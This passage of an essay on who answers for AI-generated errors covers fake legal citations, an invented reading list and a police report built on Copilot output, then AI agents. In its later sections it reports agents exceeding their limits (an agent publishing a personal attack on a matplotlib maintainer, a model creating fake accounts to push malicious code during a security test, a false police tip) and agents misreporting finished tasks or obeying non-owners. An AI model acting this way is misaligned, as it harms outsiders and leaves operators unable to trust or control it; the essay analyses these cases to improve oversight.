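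The other set of citations came from a businessman suing two banks for £89.4 million. He had used AI for legal research and passed the results to his solicitor, who submitted them to the court without checking them. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one invented decision was attributed to the judge considering the application. The court accepted the client's apology and referred the solicitor to his regulator, because lawyers may not rely on a client to get the law right.

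A barrister had also seen these documents and advised against the application, apparently without noticing the fake cases. The court did not refer him to his regulator, partly because he had not put the material before the court. So the main responsibility went to the person who presented the words to others as reliable, rather than to the person who generated them or the one who only read them. This fits the view that a company adopts an AI's statement by inviting people to rely on it.

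The High Court of Justice also made a small mistake. Its appendix on foreign cases lists the penalty in *Mata* as $5,000 for each of the two lawyers and the firm, whereas Charlotin records one penalty that they shared. Nobody has suggested that AI was involved, but the mistake shows a limit of checking only that a cited case exists. A lawyer who looked up *Mata* would have found it and could still have repeated the wrong figure.

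### Why journals refuse to list an AI as an author

Medical journals reached a similar position through their rules on authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, says authors must contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Accountability includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about the paper's accuracy.

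An AI can arguably do much of what the ICMJE's first two criteria for authorship describe, which are contributing to the work and drafting or revising it. But the last criterion is accountability, and since 2023 the ICMJE has recommended that chatbots not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The human authors must disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for what it produced.

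Human authors may be unable to judge every part of their own paper. A statistician on a cancer trial may not be able to assess the pathology, and some physics papers have thousands of authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors therefore expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for each part they did not do themselves. This approach works well for AI too, provided that a human answers for every part an AI wrote. A reader who finds an error in the AI's summary of earlier studies can then write to a particular person who is obliged to look into it.

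Journals have traditionally enforced these duties by correcting or retracting papers. In 2026 arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before publication, and some conferences also introduced penalties for invented references. Invented references are useful evidence for enforcers because even someone who does not understand the research can confirm that a cited article does not exist, and an author who had tried to read the article would have found out. But their absence proves little, because an author can run the bibliography through a checking program and still leave an AI's false description of a real study in the text.

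People who know that AI can invent sources may still fail to catch the invented ones. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert report on deepfakes that cited nonexistent academic articles. The false citations appeared because the expert, Jeff Hancock, had used AI to help draft the report. Hancock was first author on the paper that gave AI-mediated communication its usual definition.

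### A reading list of invented books

Newsrooms put the responsibility on the organisation. Under the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and its partners published in November 2023, media outlets are always accountable for what they publish. Similarly, publishers that sign up to the code of the German Press Council, the press's self-regulatory body, bear ethical responsibility for all their editorial content, including content that AI generated. The Council cannot fine anyone. Its most severe sanction is a public reprimand, which the publication is expected to print.

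In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist but were attributed to real authors, including *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel credited to Isabel Allende. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had carried the same supplement. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and not checked it. King Features had sold the supplement to the newspapers, and neither newsroom had examined it before publication.

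Once readers noticed, the parties soon divided the blame. The writer said the mistake was entirely his. King Features stopped working with him, saying he had broken its AI policy. The *Sun-Times* pointed out that its newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement, but it acknowledged that the list was unacceptable, removed the section from its digital edition and promised clearer labels on material from outside suppliers.

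The writer deserves most of the blame for the list, since he knew how he had made it. But the syndicator or the newspapers could have searched for the 15 titles in about five minutes. This is diffuse responsibility in Jiang and Naumov's sense. Each also had an excuse for not checking, because newspapers buy finished pages partly to avoid editing them.

That excuse is reasonable between the newspaper and its supplier, but it should carry no weight with readers. They had bought the *Sun-Times* and probably had no idea that King Features was involved. The Paris Charter's principle gives the right result here, and so did the Hamm court when it held a cosmetic-surgery company responsible for its contractor's chatbot. A label that names the supplier is useful, but it does not turn the supplement into somebody else's newspaper. (Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, a publisher's exemption from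 labelling AI text also depends on review and editorial responsibility.)

### Responsible "when duly empowered"

People who work in public relations write in their clients' or employers' names, usually without signing, so their codes on AI have to address the relation between the practitioner and the organisation. Members of the Global Alliance (2025), an international federation of public-relations associations, agree to its seven principles for responsible AI when they renew their membership. The third principle makes practitioners and their organisations, "when duly empowered", answerable for any content they make, publish or pass on, whether AI wrote all of it or only helped. This responsibility includes checking facts and using trusted sources.

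The Global Alliance does not explain the phrase "duly empowered", which could grammatically apply to the practitioners, the organisations or both. The most sensible reading is that practitioners answer for AI content only if they had the authority to do something about it. The water company's reviewer, who had no means of checking the line about jug filters, would then not be responsible for it. On this reading, the principle is fairer than holding the last person who handled the text responsible.

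But an organisation could abuse the condition. If nobody below the directors has the power to stop a message, and the directors never read messages, everyone can say they were not duly empowered. The condition should therefore excuse only individuals. An organisation always has the power to stop its own messages, and if it has given that power to no one, it should answer for that too.

In October 2023, the International Communications Consultancy Organisation (ICCO), which represents public-relations agencies, adopted the more practical Warsaw Principles. *Principles for Ethical Use of AI in Public Relations* (Forsgård, 2023) tells agencies to check facts before publication against sources outside AI tools, because those tools often get things wrong. It also tells them to have human experts review crisis messages before release and native-level speakers check AI translations. The water company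 would have avoided the error about filters if it had followed the advice on crisis messages, and the advice on translation would protect its Polish-speaking customers.

Neither text specifies a penalty. An association can still discipline or expel a member under its general code of ethics, but nobody needs a licence to work in public relations, so an expelled practitioner can keep practising. Clients can do more by ending a contract, but they may not want to if the misleading message served their interests. The public that received the message has no part in either process. By Bovens's definition, these codes create duties but only weak accountability.

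### A football match that never took place

In public bodies, a false statement can pass through many offices before it reaches anyone outside. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which brings together the council, the police and others, decided that Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters should not attend their club's football match against Aston Villa in the city on 6 November. The group acted largely on the advice of West Midlands Police, and the match was played without any Maccabi supporters in the ground.

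On 24 October the police gave this group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent British match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. In a letter to MPs, the chief constable, Guildford (2026), traced the claim to 5 September, when an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of planning the operation, who included it in his plan. On 17 September the manager repeated it at a meeting of the operation's leaders. By the time it reached the report, the claim was seven weeks old and had appeared in several police documents, which may well have made it look established.

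Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the Chief Inspector of Constabulary to the Home Secretary, places the decision to ban the fans eight days before the report, though newspaper accounts often suggest that this invented match led to the ban. He found that the police's oral briefing on the day of the decision had not contained the report's inaccuracies, but he thought they would have been in the minds of the commanders who recommended the ban.

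Other AI material did arrive in time. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, concludes that some key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The police had put questionable claims of this kind in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October. AI errors therefore probably contributed to the advice, but nobody has shown that the group would have decided differently without them.

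Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and links only the West Ham match to Copilot. Another inaccuracy was the claim that the Netherlands had deployed 5,000 police officers in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". Cooke thinks confirmation bias influenced the force, because its assessment overstated evidence that Maccabi's fans were to blame for the disorder. If he is right, banning AI would have prevented some of the errors but not the bias that let them through.

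The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the report had not gone through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the operation took no part in preparing the report.

### What happened to the chief constable

The chief constable appeared before the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December 2025 and denied that the West Ham claim came from AI, attributing it to "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He then wrote to correct this, explaining that he had learned about the use of Copilot on 9 January. The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, since the use of Copilot was unauthorised and staff had not told him about it. But it found that he had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Five weeks after he was asked directly about AI, he still did not have the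 right answer, although others in the force did.

By mid-January the chief constable of West Midlands Police had announced his retirement. *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism* (Jacques, 2026) reports that he blamed a "political and media frenzy" that had become harmful to the force. The Home Secretary said he had done the right thing. He received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). The JC reports that his temporary successor paused the use of Copilot throughout the force.

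Formal discipline has been slower. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) opened an investigation on 19 January and said that those who prepared and delivered the report had a duty to make reasonable efforts to ensure it was accurate. On 26 August it announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, a senior officer and a member of staff for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, that the senior officer failed to make sure the report was accurate, and that the former chief constable failed to scrutinise it properly. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

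These cases overlap because each person had a different duty. The researcher had to say where a claim came from, the report's author had to check it, and the chief had to ask whether anyone had checked it. None of them was excused because someone else had neglected a duty.

It was less clear who answered for the ban itself. The region's elected police commissioner told MPs that "accountability and liability" rested with the Safety Advisory Group and that the police had not made the decision. Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* reports the Home Secretary as saying that the final decision on what the police recommended was the chief constable's. The Home Affairs Committee held the city council ultimately responsible, but considered the police's advice the main reason for the decision and criticised the group for not questioning that advice. These statements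 are compatible if the council answers for the ban and the police for the evidence. Still, a Maccabi supporter could easily have gone from one office to another without getting an explanation.

### Whether sanctions have reduced errors

After the *Mata* case in 2023, the programmer Willison expected the story to spread widely enough to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later he called this naive. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in Charlotin's database in July 2025. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal AI, found 2,184 in the version of 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The list grew by about four cases a day from July 2025 to May 2026, and by about five a day from then to October.

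These numbers do not prove that sanctions have failed. Far more people use AI for legal work than in 2023, and judges and opponents now know what to look for, so the error rate per filing could have fallen while the count rose. Charlotin also keeps adding older cases as he learns of them, and includes a few in which a court suspected AI use but did not confirm it. Many of those caught were representing themselves, so threats to a lawyer's career do not affect them. The count does show, however, that publicity and fines did not soon make the problem rare.

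Small fines give lawyers little reason to check AI-assisted briefs for invented cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse" and then fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Looking up every case in a brief might take 40 minutes, or $200 of billable time. A lawyer who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that the brief contains an invented case would expect to lose only $20 in fines by not checking, even if the court always notices. The fine would have to be $10,000 for the expected loss to equal the cost of checking.

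Lawyers risk more than a fine. A referral to the regulator can end a career, and Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer caught this way loses all credibility with the court. He added that some still win because they were right about the law. That is fair when the client did nothing wrong, because dismissing the claim would punish the client for something only the lawyer could have prevented. The case for dismissal is stronger when people represent themselves, and an English court has struck out the appeal of a former solicitor who cited 25 cases that did not exist.

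Higher fines would not help much if lawyers do not suspect anything is wrong. In a Californian case described by the High Court of Justice, a judge told lawyers about two false citations in their brief. They removed those two and filed a revised version that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Despite having every reason to be careful by then, they evidently assumed the judge had found everything. Specialist tools do not remove the need for checking either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which AI tools designed for legal research gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

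The judges in *Ayinde* noted that English lawyers already had plenty of guidance on AI and concluded that publishing more would not be enough. Some courts now ask people filing documents to take a specific step. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one American state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. This adds little to a lawyer's duties, but it reminds the person filing to check the citations while there is still time. No one has yet published a comparison of error rates before and after such a rule.

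### Whether the blame falls on juniors

Senior people have faced consequences in some recent cases. A chief constable left his job over an AI error and his answers about it before anyone had disciplined the staff member who ran the searches. The High Court cleared a paralegal and referred her supervisor to his regulator.

But in the London housing case the trainee barrister came closest to prison, and the freelance writer was the only person known to have lost work over the reading list. Both had done something seriously wrong, but they had also worked within arrangements that relied on one poorly supervised person to get everything right, and the organisations that benefited from those arrangements suffered much less. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because a firm that quietly dismisses an assistant over an AI mistake will not appear in any database.

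A duty attached to a signature can make this worse. If a partner tells a new associate to sign the filings, a rule that punishes only the signer protects the partner. Marshall worried about this, and it is a reason to welcome the 1993 change to Rule 11. The High Court's plan to question managing partners goes further, because it concerns what they did to prevent errors, not only whether the firm should share a fine.

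Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests asking, in such cases, whether the junior could have caught the error and whether anyone would have listened. The barrister could have looked up her five cases for free on the National Archives website, so she was not a crumple zone, however bad her supervision may have been. The paralegal would have been one if the court had assigned blame by the name on the email.

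### Owners, checks, records and corrections

The practices that worked best in these cases are old. A text needs an owner who can explain where its claims came from and has the power to withhold it. Rule 11 meets the first requirement by requiring an individual's name, and the Global Alliance's condition, read generously, covers the second. The communications manager would be the natural owner of the water company's contamination notice, because the manager decided when to send it. Naming the reviewer instead would meet a formal requirement, but the decision would still belong to someone else.

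The owner should arrange a check against a source outside the AI before release. The officers in Birmingham might have questioned the West Ham match if each document that mentioned it had carried the note "from Copilot, not checked". Without such a note, every repetition makes a claim look better supported than it is. An organisation should therefore check a claim when it first enters its files, and again before publishing anything that could hurt people.

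Records protect careful people as well as exposing careless ones. Internal emails and notes of calls cleared the paralegal, but the barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice and could no longer show where the cases had come from. A police officer typed up his handwritten notes eight days after meeting Dutch commanders and then threw the originals away, and Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had told him. Keeping a record of prompts and drafts would have taken almost no effort in either case. The chief constable would also have learned from such a record within minutes that his force had used AI.

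When an error gets out, the correction should reach the people who relied on the text. In *Mata*, for example, the judge ordered the lawyers to write to each judge whose name they had misused. Courts also consider how quickly and truthfully people explain their errors, which gives people a reason not to delay. If a water company has wrongly told 10,000 homes to trust their jug filters, it should send the correction to the same homes, by the same route and in its own name, before it works out which member of staff to blame.

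## AI agents that send messages without approval

All these practices assume that somebody in the organisation knows a text exists before it goes out. That may not be true when the text comes from an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. A person gives the agent a goal, such as fixing bugs in scientific software, and the agent works out the steps, including whether to write to somebody, whom to write to and what to say.

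The person or organisation that sets an agent running, usually called its operator, may never have heard of the people the agent writes to, whereas a company that puts a chatbot on its website has at least decided that the chatbot will talk to customers who ask it questions. This makes such agents the strongest case for Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine's makers and users could not predict.

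### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in the Python language that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. By early 2026 they were receiving so many poor contributions written with AI that they required a human to be involved in each one and to show an understanding of the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, describes what happened when he applied this policy.

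In February 2026 the AI agent MJ Rathbun proposed a small code change that it reported would make one operation 36% faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a memory, a schedule and a computer's tools so the model can work unattended. Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal. He had set the task aside for beginners to learn from, and writing it up had taken him longer than making the change would have. Shambaugh says the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

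On 11 February the agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website. It had looked up Shambaugh's past work and accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It blamed his decision on prejudice and insecurity, and claimed he was protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. The agent then posted a link to the attack under the closed proposal. Its next post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), called this a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" as a lesson.

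About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its website. The agent apologised in another post, but the attack stayed up.

Then the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted sentences that Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that an AI had invented them because his website blocked AI programs from reading it. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations came from AI, and Shambaugh reports that its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. He regards this as accountability working, since readers knew whom to complain to, whereas nobody yet knew who was behind MJ Rathbun.

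### What the operator had asked for

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In the account that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It was supposed to find bugs, fix them and submit the results, and to blog often so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

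The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally and did nothing else. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

A text file set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. The file's "only real rule" was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information. Nothing in it mentioned attacking people. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

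Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack him, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's public activity fits the first possibility, because it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. But this shows only that software was posting, and the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point.

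### Agents that misreport what they have done

The operator relied on the agent to report its own work, which may be unwise. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and access to a chat server, and each had an owner who had set it up and controlled it.

Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program to protect a secret. It did not properly check that the secret was gone.

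The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so their results show that these failures can happen, not how often they do. The agents also resisted some attempts, including a request to help forge emails. They usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone. This is a small reason to doubt that MJ Rathbun needed as little guidance as its operator claimed, although the operator had explicitly told it to schedule its own work.

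An employer can usually expect employees to ignore a stranger's orders and to report truthfully, partly because they could lose their jobs. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that operators cannot count on AI agents to do either. An operator who supervises an agent only by asking it for updates may therefore learn about a harmful message from the person it harmed.

### The security test that reached a real maintainer

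In July 2026 another agent put pressure on a software maintainer, this time while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models with a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

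AISI's *Incident Report* accepts part of the responsibility, acknowledging that AISI's design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had no system for watching the test as it ran. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI did not think these instructions fully explained what happened, because agents sometimes broke out of the task's limits even when their instructions were correct.

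Anthropic's first statement was about testing in general and called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October the company was more direct about its own model. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not reliably acted as intended. The company also pointed out that the faulty instructions had made success within the rules very difficult, if not impossible.

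These accounts are compatible, because AISI was responsible for where the agent could act and Anthropic for how the model tended to behave. AISI could not have relied on the model to recognise the danger. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated situations, the model often carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people, and found similar results in other companies' models.

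The maintainer in this case was in a better position than Shambaugh. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, told GitHub, which hosted the project, what had happened, and helped it notify the users the agent had contacted. But the agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions three days before the alert.

### Whether the operator answers for everything

One view is that operators answer for everything their agents do, as employers answer for their staff. Schneier and Sanders defend this view for companies' chatbots. A clear advantage is that someone in Shambaugh's position would need to deal with only one person, who could take down the post, explain how it came about and shut off the agent.

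A comment from MJ Rathbun's account argued against this view, claiming that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the agent's instructions. But an operator has more control than a boss. The operator could have taken away the agent's access to the website or switched it off, which is easier than stopping an employee. The comment also suggested that a boss who objects only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. That seems backwards if the boss could have objected earlier.

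Whether the operator deserves blame depends partly on which version of events is true. An operator who ordered the attack is as much to blame as someone who wrote it by hand. If the operator's account is accurate, any blame is for choices made earlier. The operator could not have predicted this post, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. But an agent told to hold strong opinions and not back down is likely to be unfair to somebody eventually if it publishes posts that nobody has checked. The operator had also turned down the chance to deal with maintainers' comments personally.

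Foresight matters much less for what happened after the agent reported the reaction. By then the operator knew that something had gone wrong and could have read the post in five minutes. Leaving it online was the operator's own decision. If the operator was in California, AB 316 would also rule out the defence that the agent had acted autonomously.

This answer is hard to apply when the person responsible cannot be found, as in Shambaugh's case. He wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it is running on. The operator came forward voluntarily but stayed anonymous.

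### Dividing responsibility by who could have prevented the attack

Others could have made the attack on Shambaugh less likely or taken it down. OpenClaw's developers chose to let agents rewrite their own personality files. The companies behind the language models could have trained them to refuse to write such attacks, and Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would have refused if he had asked for one through their websites. GitHub hosted the agent's website and could have removed the post after a complaint.

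Developers can evidently reduce this behavior. Anthropic replayed the AISI incident without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, while newer Anthropic models did so in no more than 13%. AISI cautioned that the newer models mentioned more often that they were being tested, so they may not behave as well when they believe a situation is real.

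But a model's developer could not easily have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Requests to criticise a maintainer for rejecting code are also often legitimate, and a model that refused them all would block fair complaints.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) divides responsibility more formally. His principle is that no independent party can make promises on behalf of another, so each is responsible for what it accepts and acts on. He holds the model's provider responsible for responding to a request, and the agent software responsible for acting on the response. The agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility", although negligence by others can shift the blame.

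Burgess's principle places responsibility on whoever accepts a service, not on whoever supplies it, which is why much of it falls on the owner. This works well for parties that chose to take part, but Shambaugh accepted no service. He was attacked only because he had turned down the agent's work, so the principle does not establish what he is owed.

If the operator, OpenClaw's developers, several AI companies and GitHub were each responsible for a share of the harm, Shambaugh might have to pursue all of them. As with the dental practice and its rented chatbot, it would be fairer for the operator to answer to him for the whole post and then recover part of any cost from others at fault. Dividing responsibility causes fewer problems in the AISI test, because both organisations were known, had records and could investigate their own part.

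### Requiring approval before an agent speaks in public

A stricter rule would bar agents from publishing or sending anything to outsiders until a person has approved it. If MJ Rathbun's operator was telling the truth, this rule might well have stopped the attack, because the operator would have had to read a thousand words of insults about a named volunteer and choose to publish them. Some people would have done so, but they would then have made the attack their own and could not have blamed the agent.

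If the operator ordered the attack, requiring approval would not have prevented it, but would have left a record of who was responsible, if the operator kept it.

The rule would also be a heavy burden. Much of what a coding agent writes is routine, such as "I have fixed the spelling in line 40". An operator who had to approve 100 such messages a day would probably check them no better than the water company's clerk checked 400 drafts.

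Approval is more useful if operators reserve it for messages that can do serious harm. An agent might freely answer technical questions about its own code, but need approval to publish an article, contact a stranger or make a claim about a named person's character. Under this rule, the attack on Shambaugh would have needed approval on at least two of these grounds.

Two recent sets of guidance advise organisations to decide where an AI agent needs human approval. The first, from the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA), is an advisory called ESA 22. In *AI Can Act. Communicators Are Still Accountable*, Bagdade and Skogrand (2026) explain that practitioners should establish where they need human judgement and approval before an agent speaks for an organisation. They write that when people ask who is accountable, the answer "cannot be 'the AI'". The second, Singapore's Model AI Governance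 Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

PRSA's guidance is for communications professionals, and Singapore's voluntary framework is for organisations, so neither would have covered a private individual running an experiment at home. For such people, the rules of the platforms where their agents post probably matter more.

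### Permissions, names, records and a way to stop

When nobody approves an agent's messages, the operator needs other safeguards, and the most reliable is to limit what the agent can do. MJ Rathbun's only real rule was an instruction, which a model may misinterpret or ignore, and it was in a file that the agent could edit. If the agent's permissions had let it save blog posts only to a private folder, the operator could still have followed its work, and the public would not have seen the attack.

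Listing what an agent may do is safer than listing what it may not. In another case from July 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Permitting the model only to read pages and click links would have prevented the false tip, even if no one had thought of police forms.

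People also need to be able to identify an agent's operator. Shambaugh wants laws on operators' liability and on tracing agents to their owners, which platforms would have to enforce. Publishing every operator's name would go too far, since some people have good reasons to stay anonymous online. Platforms could instead require operators to register privately, label their agents' accounts, and pass on complaints. Registration would work better against careless operators than malicious ones, since someone planning harassment could give a false name or pass the agent off as a human. In this case, the problem was carelessness, if the operator is telling the truth.

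Records make it possible to find out who did what. AISI had transcripts of all 122 runs of its challenge and could identify 19 unsanctioned actions. Shambaugh had just the agent's public activity and could only estimate the odds that a human had ordered the attack. The operator's messages to the agent would probably have settled the question. Agents can misreport their own work, so the software that carries out their actions should keep the record, and the agents should not be able to change it.

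Someone must also watch the agent, or a means of stopping it will be of little use. AISI needed an hour once it had noticed the problem, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip. Since the incident, AISI has introduced live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A person with one agent at home cannot watch it all night, but can set it to pause after a complaint or when nobody has checked on it for a day. Those settings would have stopped MJ Rathbun long before the end of its 59 hours.

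Stopping an agent does not correct what it has already published. MJ Rathbun apologized in a separate post, which people who followed a link to the attack could easily miss. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account because he wanted the public record to survive. The operator could have preserved that record and still corrected the attack with a notice at the top saying that an AI had written the post, that nobody had checked it, and which claims were false.
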